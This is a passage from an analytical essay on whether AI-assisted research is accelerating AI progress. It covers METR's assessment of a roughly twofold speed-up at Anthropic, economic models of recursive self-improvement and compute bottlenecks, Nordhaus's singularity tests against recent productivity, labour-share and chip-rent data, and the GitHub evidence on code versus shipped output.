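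To estimate the speedup for the whole company, he uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which research speed is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, a 2.83x gain per researcher makes research 1.77x as fast, and doubling research speed takes a gain of about 3.5x. That 3.5x is much less than Cotra's 10x, which allows for training compute that doesn't speed up and for ideas that get harder to find.

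Kwa also gives Anthropic's code output for the previous two quarters. Applying his formulas to all three quarters shows how AI's contribution may have changed.

| Quarter | Code per contributor | Research speed | Research speed if AI code is 1.83x as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5x | 1.29x | 1.09x |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8x | 1.62x | 1.37x |
| Q2 2026 | 8x | 1.77x | 1.50x |

The first row is too low to explain why Anthropic's scores had begun rising almost twice as fast by then. Models released in late 2025 also came from earlier research, when AI wrote even less of the code. So something else must have contributed a good deal at first, as both nostalgebraist and METR believe. By the second quarter of 2026, AI's help with coding could account for most of a doubling, but only if the extra code was nearly as useful as the old.

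METR's account therefore involves a coincidence. If the pace was close to double throughout, but other causes produced most of the acceleration in late 2025 and AI produced 80% of it a year later, then the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. A fading boost from reinforcement learning would have that effect. dprkay's guess that progress was about 1.5x as fast for much of 2026, and about 2x as fast only recently, avoids the coincidence. METR's chart has too few models to tell whether the pace stayed at about double or was still rising.

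### Crossing a line nobody can measure exactly

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safety measures for increasingly capable models, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra explains that Anthropic meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

Anthropic's statements about how much AI accelerates its research moved closer to a doubling over the course of 2026. In April, it wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview that the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling. In August, it said in its public risk report that research was significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version that METR read was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but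 Anthropic also said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

Brinsa reports that METR calculated a 1.97x acceleration from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but METR thought these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

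Anthropic wrote in its filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. The confidence interval from the benchmark data, 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to distinguish a company just below the threshold from one just above it.

Outsiders can redo parts of the AECI analysis, as dprkay did from the published chart, but they can't check METR's reasons for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR says it saw evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The same evidence could help test nostalgebraist's explanation. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

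Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That is a real drawback of openness, though Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping its methods secret.

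METR took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

### What OpenAI and Google have shown

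METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and neither OpenAI nor Google has published a comparable estimate of how much faster it is improving its models. Both companies have released more about the work their agents do. Naam used little Anthropic data in his critique of AI forecasts because Anthropic had not published records as detailed as OpenAI's. In OpenAI's records, agents completed more research tasks over the course of 2026, but their reliability on short tasks improved slowly.

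OpenAI's researchers were also using agents much more. By dprkay's reading of the company's chart, the top tenth of researchers by usage each used at least $7,500 worth of agents a day by mid-August, at public prices, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. This measures effort more than results, since failed runs cost money too. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that could advance deep learning by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon describes AI automating some parts of research, with people still involved.

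An outside group with access to unreleased models at OpenAI and Google could check whether those companies have also sped up since late 2025. Public releases alone might leave this in doubt, as Mowshowitz thinks they did for Anthropic. If OpenAI's pace has barely changed even though its researchers use agents as heavily as Anthropic's do, AI assistance becomes a less likely explanation for the doubling at Anthropic.

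## Would a speed-up in AI research feed on itself?

METR believes Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because AI helps with the research. The pace could keep rising, stay at double the old rate, or fall back. Better AI adds to the research effort, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make. The outcome depends on which effect is larger.

### The standard model

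The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. Let *R* be research input, the combined effort that goes into improving the software. The growth rate of *A* is proportional to

*R*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*)

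The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. If it is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If it is lower, progress less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If it is 1, doubling the quality of the software halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

Better software increases *R* only once AI does the research, because the same chips can then run more AI researchers or more capable ones. If *R* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), and each doubling of *A* takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the last. Progress therefore speeds up if *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

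With *β* = 1, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before if *r* = 1.2, and about 1.23 times as long if *r* = 0.7. The first doubling in the table takes six months by assumption.

| Doubling | Time at *r* = 1.2 | Time at *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 5.2 months | 7.4 months |
| Third | 4.5 months | 9.1 months |
| Fifth | 3.4 months | 13.8 months |
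| Tenth | 1.7 months | 39 months |
| All ten | 2.9 years | 15.1 years |

At *r* = 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 46 months. No real software can improve without limit, so the model must break down before then. At *r* = 0.7, the software keeps improving forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

A high *r* produces no acceleration if the technology doesn't do the research that improves it. Under Moore's law, chip density doubled about five times for every doubling of research effort, which is an *r* of about 5, but denser chips did not replace the engineers.

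### Estimates of *r*

On a steady trend, *r* is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research input. It equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research input. Both rates are measurable in principle.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) give the most detailed estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a study for the research group Forethought. They started with Epoch AI's data on image-recognition programs and then made five adjustments.

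| Step | *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other gains after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger hardware with fresh easy ideas | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

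Every step involves judgment. For the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden chose to multiply by 2, which lies between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. If the other steps stay in proportion, using 1.7 would give a final *r* of about 1.0, and using 2.5 would give about 1.5. The cut from 3 to 1.7 comes from comparing two image-recognition studies. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which held the level of ability fixed, found a doubling time of 16 months.

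Davidson and Houlden therefore spread their probability for *r* evenly on a log scale from 0.4 to 3.6. This gives about a 60% chance that *r* exceeds 1, but that figure depends on where they centred the range and how wide they made it.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, used a more direct method. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen each year to about a third of the previous year's amount, and they assume that research input has roughly tripled each year. Dividing the rate of algorithmic progress by the growth rate of research input gives 1. But the estimates of algorithmic progress they collected range from 1.5x a year for small training runs to 10x a year for the whole development process. If research input triples in every case, the ratio ranges from just under 0.4 to 2.1.

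Better data could narrow this range, but headcounts include many employees who do no research, and nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend running AI agents for research. Even a perfect estimate would describe a period when people did most of the research, so it might not apply to AI systems doing research, which could be better or worse than people at finding the remaining ideas.

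### If experiments need chips

An AI researcher with a good idea still has to test it, and tests use computing power. A software loop can make labour abundant while the number of chips stays the same. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

*R* = (*αL*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

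Here *L* is human and AI labour, *C* is compute for experiments, *α* sets the weight on labour, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Labour can easily replace compute if *σ* is well above 1 and can hardly replace it if *σ* is near 0. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, *L*^*α* *C*^(1 − *α*).

Suppose the weights are equal and compute stays fixed while AI multiplies the amount of labour.

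| Elasticity *σ* | Research input with 10x labour | With 100x labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 1.98x | 2x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | No limit |

At *σ* = 0.5, adding AI researchers can at most double research input. The feedback weakens long before research input reaches that limit. At the start, 1% more labour adds 0.5% to research input, but only 0.09% once labour has grown tenfold. A loop that started with an *r* of 1.2 would by then have an *r* of about 0.2.

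In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate *σ* from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how spending responded to changes in the price of compute relative to labour. When chips get cheaper, a company should spend a larger share of its budget on compute if compute and labour are good substitutes, and a smaller share if they are poor substitutes, because it still needs both. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. It is unclear whether larger models require larger experiments. If they do, a company that buys ten times as many chips may not be able to run many more useful experiments.

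Researchers' guesses suggest that compute is only a mild bottleneck. Those interviewed for the *AI 2027* scenario thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by 40%, which gives compute an exponent of about 0.2 in a Cobb-Douglas function. Company budgets suggest that compute for experiments matters more than this, because a company is unlikely to spend heavily on something it could largely do without. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

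### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether present AI, which does only part of the research, already makes progress accelerate by itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Their main condition is a product of three factors:

return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

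Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Their product is the further percentage improvement in algorithms that a 1% improvement leads to after one pass around the loop. If that further improvement is more than 1%, growth speeds up.

They use the ratio of 1 for the return to research. For the last factor, they find that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points on the ECI. The loop therefore sustains itself if a 6.5-point gain multiplies research effort by at least 2.7, which is about 15% per point.

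They then compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear gain in productivity. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them 4x as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x is very likely too high. The 4x also applies only to labour. If research effort rises with the square root of labour, it only doubles, a gain of about 4% per point.

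In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham conclude that the feedback is probably too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration at present, but that it seems to be getting stronger and could soon become strong enough. They describe the calibration as very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The result is sensitive to the return to research. If algorithms improve 10x a year, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. But if research input is now growing much faster than 3x a year, the return is lower and the threshold higher. That is possible, since OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is therefore a fairly weak reason to doubt that a self-sustaining acceleration had begun by mid-2026.

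The condition also differs from some common definitions of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without people, and says this has not happened yet. Such a system could exist even if *r* were 0.7. It would replace the human researchers and probably speed up progress a great deal at first, but each later improvement would take longer than the last.

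### The case for an explosion

Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen after AI took over all the research at a company. They assumed the company replaced each human researcher with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while compute stayed fixed. In their formula, the extra speed makes software progress 5.5 times as fast and the extra copies another 2.8 times, or 15 times in total. They used a more cautious median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made some of the easy discoveries.

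They also assumed a limit to software efficiency, guessing that software could still become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient (6 to 16 factors of ten), and they made *r* fall steadily as software approached that limit. If *r* starts at 1.2 and the limit is ten factors of ten away, *r* drops below 1 once software has improved about 50-fold. Progress then slows but is still much faster than today.

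AI made more than three years of progress within one year in about 60% of these simulations, and more than ten years in about 20%. Davidson and Houlden don't have much confidence in the exact numbers. The model also assumes that *σ* is 1, so it leaves out the severe compute bottleneck that a lower value would create.

Other feedback loops may add to the one in software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models research in other sectors and a loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth can become explosive if all the loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if no single one would. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of tasks in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years.

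The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti object that growth would trail off because of "endogenous dampening". As AI workers become abundant, the tasks that only people can do hold back output, and each additional AI worker adds less. Davidson and colleagues, in their World Commerce Review column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, accept that such bottlenecks are important but argue that AI can overcome them by taking over new tasks quickly enough. So the two sides disagree largely about how fast AI can learn the remaining work.

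There is some evidence that AI is learning the parts of research that depend on judgment. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

### Why an acceleration might run out

AI may speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times as efficient cuts the total compute from 100 units to 55, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total only to 50.5, and the overall gain cannot exceed 2x. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work whose results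 are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of models.

An experiment with NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train faster, showed a similar pattern. AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one problem, and stronger models may get further before they stall. Still, if *r* were well above 1 for today's agents, extra spending on them should be more productive than this.

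A third difficulty is that research takes time even with unlimited staff. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. However many engineers work on it, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. AI researchers face the same limit when one experiment depends on the result of another. A million of them are also useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work.

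Standard models, including the one with *λ* and *β*, assume that a given percentage increase in researchers always has the same proportional effect on the speed of progress. Trammell adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which rises as tools for dividing and coordinating the work improve. If those tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly, an explosion takes longer, and if they improve too slowly, automation raises the growth rate but doesn't make it keep rising. With this limit, an *r* above 1 is necessary for an explosion but not sufficient. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to an explosion.

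Better algorithms may also be useful only with more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones. With a fixed number of chips, AI researchers might design better methods that their company has too little compute to use. But companies have been buying more chips every year, so they had reason to look for methods that work at large scale. Researchers with a fixed supply might look for, and find, methods that work with the chips they have.

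### Why one doubling fits both cases

Suppose software has been doubling every six months and help from AI cuts this to three. If *r* is 1.2, the next two doublings take 2.6 and 2.3 months. If *r* is 0.7, they take 3.7 and 4.5 months. Counting the three-month doubling, the first two doublings after the speed-up take 5.6 months in one case and 6.7 in the other. METR's measurement at Anthropic, a 1.9-fold acceleration with a wide confidence interval, is much too rough to detect that difference. The difference is obvious by the fifth doubling, which takes 1.7 months if *r* is 1.2 and 6.9 if it is 0.7.

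Growth in staff and chips makes the two cases harder to tell apart, because it can keep a weak loop from fading. Let *g* be the growth rate of these outside inputs. Without help from AI, software grows at *r* × *g*. If AI then multiplies the effect of those inputs in proportion to software quality, and *r* is below 1, the growth rate settles at

*r* × *g* / (1 − *r*)

This rate is 1/(1 − *r*) times the old one, or exactly double at *r* = 0.5. The pace would stay at double for as long as staff and chips kept growing at the same rate. A company that measured a doubling could therefore be seeing either the start of an explosion or the full effect of a weak feedback loop.

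*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) reserves the term recursive self-improvement for gains that continue along a sequence of systems in which each helps produce the next. A useful test is whether the pace rises a second and third time while staff and chips grow no faster than before. A slowdown in chip supply would be even more informative. In the example with *r* = 0.5, halving the growth of outside inputs would eventually halve the pace of progress, but if *r* were above 1 and there were no other bottleneck, progress would keep accelerating.

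Companies could also measure the feedback directly. They could randomly assign successive models to teams and check whether each extra ECI point raises research output by 15% or more. To estimate *σ*, they could vary how much AI labour and compute each team gets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier method, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, to find the group size beyond which more agents stop helping. If that size rises quickly from one generation of models to the next, his objection is much weaker.

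Company budgets could provide evidence without an experiment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track the number of researchers, the uses of their compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. Older data suggest that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If so, the formulas of Cunningham and colleagues roughly imply that running AI researchers would have to make up at least half of all research spending for one point to raise total research effort by 15%. OpenAI's 100-fold increase means that coding agents used at most 1% of its research compute at the start of 2026. No company has published what share of its research budget coding agents take now.

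## Does the wider economy show a take-off?

Anthropic keeps its best evidence on its own speed-up confidential, but anyone can look up American output, hours worked, incomes and investment. If AI were already causing explosive growth, several of these statistics would have to move in particular directions, which the economist William Nordhaus worked out years before ChatGPT came out.

### Nordhaus's six tests

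Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, took growth of more than 20% a year as the mark of a singularity. His argument depends on how easily computers and software can replace labour and other ordinary inputs. In his model, output grows at the rate

*α* × growth of effective capital + (1 − *α*) × growth of labour

Effective capital is the amount of capital multiplied by how productive technology has made it. The weight *α* is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1%. In competitive markets, *α* equals capital's share of national income.

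Suppose effective capital grows 10% a year and labour doesn't grow. Output then grows 4% a year if capital's share of income, *α*, is 0.4, and 8% if it is 0.8. When capital replaces labour easily (an elasticity of substitution above 1), *α* rises towards 1 as capital gets more productive. The extra output also pays for more capital, which raises growth again. When the elasticity is below 1, *α* falls towards zero and scarce labour limits growth, however good computers become.

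Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25, in which technology makes capital 10% more productive every year. Growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%, and exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also soar, because total income becomes enormous even as labour's share of it becomes tiny.

Nordhaus then tested American data up to about 2015. Two of his six tests were weakly positive, three were negative and one was ambiguous. Extending the two positive trends put the singularity a century or more away. He came to the same conclusion in the published article (Nordhaus 2021).

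The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of the tests every month, along with nine other indicators. The table combines its readings with official productivity figures.

| Test | Why explosive growth implies it | Nordhaus's result | Newest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Otherwise labour holds output back | Ambiguous | Dropped, too hard to estimate |
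| Productivity growth rises | Each hour of work uses ever more capital | Negative | 2.1% a year, near the long-run average |
| Capital's share of income rises | Income shifts to the improving input | Positive | Record high, on its old trend |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Information capital piles up | Negative | Dropped, direction unclear |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | It improves fastest | Positive | Still rising |
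| Productivity speeds up outside information technology | Unmeasured gains in computing would appear there | Negative | Dropped, no regular data |

The direction of the fourth test is unclear because each machine would eventually produce much more, so capital could fall relative to output.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks twelve indicators. In July, six were neutral, four showed mild evidence of a transformation and two showed strong evidence. In May, seven were neutral, three mild and two strong. The change came from real interest rates, which moved from neutral to mild evidence. Rates should rise before explosive growth, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save.

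The word "strong" is misleading. For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019 and simulates later values as if the indicator had stayed at its 2010 level. A reading above 95% of the simulated values counts as strong evidence, and one above 80% as mild. An indicator that has climbed at the same pace since the 1990s can therefore be rated "strong" without any acceleration. The two indicators rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are both continuing old upward trends.

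### Machines, wages and the capital share

Labour received 53.0% of the output of American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calls a falling labour share the surefire marker that companies are adopting AI agents. But Nordhaus found that capital's share had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, long before AI agents existed. At the rate he used, 0.47 points a year, capital's share would take about 70 years to rise from the remaining 47% to his 80% threshold.

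If AI were replacing labour on a large scale, wages and employment should show it as well. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion, describes a version of Nordhaus's paper that also tests whether wage growth is accelerating. Growth in real hourly compensation has slowed, from 2.2% in 2024 to 1.4% in 2025 and 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. In the Stanford lab's payroll data, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has grown 1.1% a year since ChatGPT came out, compared with 2.0% in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen 3.8% a year. That may be an early sign of AI replacing workers, though economists disagree about how much of the fall is due to AI, and these young workers made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample.

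Computing meets one of Nordhaus's conditions, that its quantity must rise faster than its price falls. The world's stock of AI computing power about tripled in 2025, while a dollar bought roughly 1.5 times as much performance as the year before. The value of the stock at current prices therefore about doubled. But AI chips are still a small part of all capital. Information equipment's share of American business equipment fell from 2000 to 2015 and has only now returned to its level of the early 2000s.

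The lab also looks for machines that make more machines without human labour. It traces each dollar spent on electronics through the supply chain and calculates the share that goes to capital instead of labour. A share of 100% would mean that electronics production had become a fully automatic loop. The share is flat or falling slightly.

Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* pointed out that growth in Nordhaus's simulation accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. The acceleration comes from capital replacing labour throughout the economy, so all these tests, like national adoption figures, could miss a feedback loop confined to AI companies.

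### Is AI raising productivity?

American productivity, or output per hour worked, grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output grew 2.3%. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, but quarterly figures are volatile, and the Bureau had just revised the second quarter's from 1.4% to 2.1%.

Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle, but that only returns it to its average growth rate since 1947. The timing also counts against AI as the cause, because growth slowed from 3.2% in 2024, when coding agents barely worked, to 2.3% in 2025, as they became much better.

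Economists read the recent numbers differently. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, wrote that the economy was moving from experimenting with AI to using it structurally, and called this a productivity revival, according to Fortune (2026). Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, at first saw no effect in the national figures but changed his mind in March after a large upward revision. The Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) instead attributes the growth to recovery from a post-pandemic slump, when companies hired quickly and output per hour fell. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* stresses how few working hours involve AI.

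A rough calculation suggests that AI could have added 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to national productivity growth, enough to explain much of the difference between 1.5% and 2.2%. The share of work hours with help from AI rose by 2.2 percentage points in nearly two years, and most studies of single tasks find gains of 15% to 50%, according to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). The calculation assumes that every extra hour with AI brought a gain of that size, and that time saved on a task always turns into more output.

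If AI were responsible, productivity should have picked up most in the industries that use it most. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), sorts industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in highly exposed industries such as finance and information, but the trend in each group has been fairly consistent over time, which counts against a large effect so far.

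Official figures miss some of AI's benefits because people use many AI tools for free. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the value of generative AI to American consumers, beyond what they pay, at $172 billion a year. That is a little over half a per cent of American output, so counting all of it would have raised growth by less than 0.2 percentage points a year since ChatGPT came out.

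### Growth from building data centres

Spending on AI construction and equipment also raises output, whether or not the computers prove useful. Soto and colleagues estimate this effect by adding up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracting net imports. If a company spends $100 billion on servers and $80 billion goes to foreign suppliers, only $20 billion counts as American output. They find a meaningful contribution to growth from the start of 2025 to early 2026, but it varied widely from quarter to quarter because imports sometimes cancelled out much of the spending. Their total also includes software and computers unrelated to AI.

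This kind of growth is weak evidence of a take-off. Spending that rises from $400 billion to $700 billion adds at most $300 billion to output that year. If spending then stays at $700 billion, it adds nothing more to growth, even though the data centres keep running.

The spending does show what the companies expect. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes an economic model that works backwards from their investment plans. If the companies invest only what they expect to earn back, their plans imply that they expect average economic growth to rise from 2% to 7% a year. The 7% is best read as a measure of their confidence, and they may be wrong about demand. A company may also build for fear of losing customers to a rival.

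### Seventeen times the code, 30% more releases

AI should affect output in software first, since programmers adopted it early and heavily. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, which avoids comparing AI users with people who may be using AI privately. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

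| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

The gain shrinks at every stage between writing code and shipping a product, and again when the product reaches customers. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need time to find them.

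Each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what to build. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between the two, so more code is a very poor substitute for more review. Suppose code and review have equal weight and the amount of review stays fixed. Then 2.8 times as much code increases the stage's output to 1.24 times its original level, and even unlimited code would increase it to only 1.26 times. If that output goes into another stage like this one, the 26% gain shrinks to 10%.

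*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a bottleneck forming inside one company. In June 2025 its technology chief told the engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. Among the 802 developers studied, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper's main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, at 1.46x, because it compares developers with colleagues in the same month, which removes changes that affected everyone.

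The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, though that measure misses many kinds of defect. The study also can't show how much the extra code was worth to customers.

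The company's response shows how a bottleneck can ease. The 26% limit applies only while people do a fixed amount of review. If AI doubled both the code and the effective amount of review, output would double too. Progress could therefore look disappointing for years, then speed up once AI became good enough at the last few stages. Whether that happens depends on the quality of automated review, which neither study measured directly. Demirer and colleagues also had little data on private company software, where much of the value may lie.

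### What the rent on a chip reveals

The price of renting an AI chip changes from day to day, so it could show a take-off sooner than official statistics, which appear months late. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* why a take-off might raise this price. An Nvidia H100 chip rents for about $2 an hour and can run around ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, so each costs about 20 cents an hour. If an AI worker could replace an office worker who costs $50 an hour, companies would bid the rent up far above $2.

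Chip rents normally fall, because each new generation of chips does more work for the same money. Todd puts the usual decline at about 30% a year. In early 2026, rents rose 30% in four months, the first sharp increase. On the old trend they would have fallen 11% over that time, so they ended up about 46% above trend. Rents rose even though the supply of chips was growing rapidly. At the 2025 rate, computing power would have grown by about 44% in those four months.

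This is good evidence that demand rose faster than supply, but the cause could be a popular product. Todd mentions Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork, which can do for 30 cents a coding task that would cost $30 if a person did it. Scarce parts can also raise rents. Soto and colleagues note that memory is becoming a limit on larger AI models, and two Korean companies make about 70% of the world's supply of the most common type of memory. The same customers caused both the rise in rents and the surge in Anthropic's revenue, so the two are not independent evidence.

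A take-off doesn't require higher rents. If better algorithms let one chip do the work of ten, the supply of AI workers could grow faster than the demand for them, and rents could fall while progress accelerated. Four months of rising rents is too short a period to be strong evidence, since shortages of parts usually ease and a single product's growth slows. Rents are most informative if they keep rising for a year or more while chip makers deliver much more computing power.

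### Forty years for electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but productivity in American factories did not surge until the 1920s. At first, owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

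Computers took about as long to raise productivity growth. Large companies began buying them in the 1950s, but in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth roughly doubled around 1995, then slowed about ten years later.

During such a delay, a new technology can even make productivity look worse. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) describes this pattern, known as the productivity J-curve. Companies have to spend time and money redesigning their processes and training their staff before they see measurable results. If a firm of 100 people assigns five of them to reorganise its work around AI, its measured output may fall 5% at first, because the gains from their work appear later.

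ChatGPT is four years old. Even if AI spreads several times as fast as electricity did, its main effect on productivity could still be years away. Ordinary growth figures are therefore weak evidence against a take-off having begun inside AI companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of seeing today's figures is 90% if a take-off began there last year and 97% if it did not. Someone who thought a take-off was 20% likely should lower that estimate to about 19%.

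The same figures are strong evidence against a take-off in the economy as a whole. Christiano's slow take-off requires world output to grow about 19% a year, while American output is growing 2.3%. The long delays before earlier technologies raised productivity are also no reason to expect explosive growth later. Electricity and computers each eventually brought some decades of faster productivity growth, but economic growth never came near 20% a year. If AI follows their pattern, productivity growth could double in the 2030s without a take-off.

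## How soon could the data tell a take-off from a continued trend?

National output would confirm a take-off late. Capability scores should give an earlier warning because they arrive with every new model. How much earlier depends on how noisy the scores are and how often a new model sets a record.

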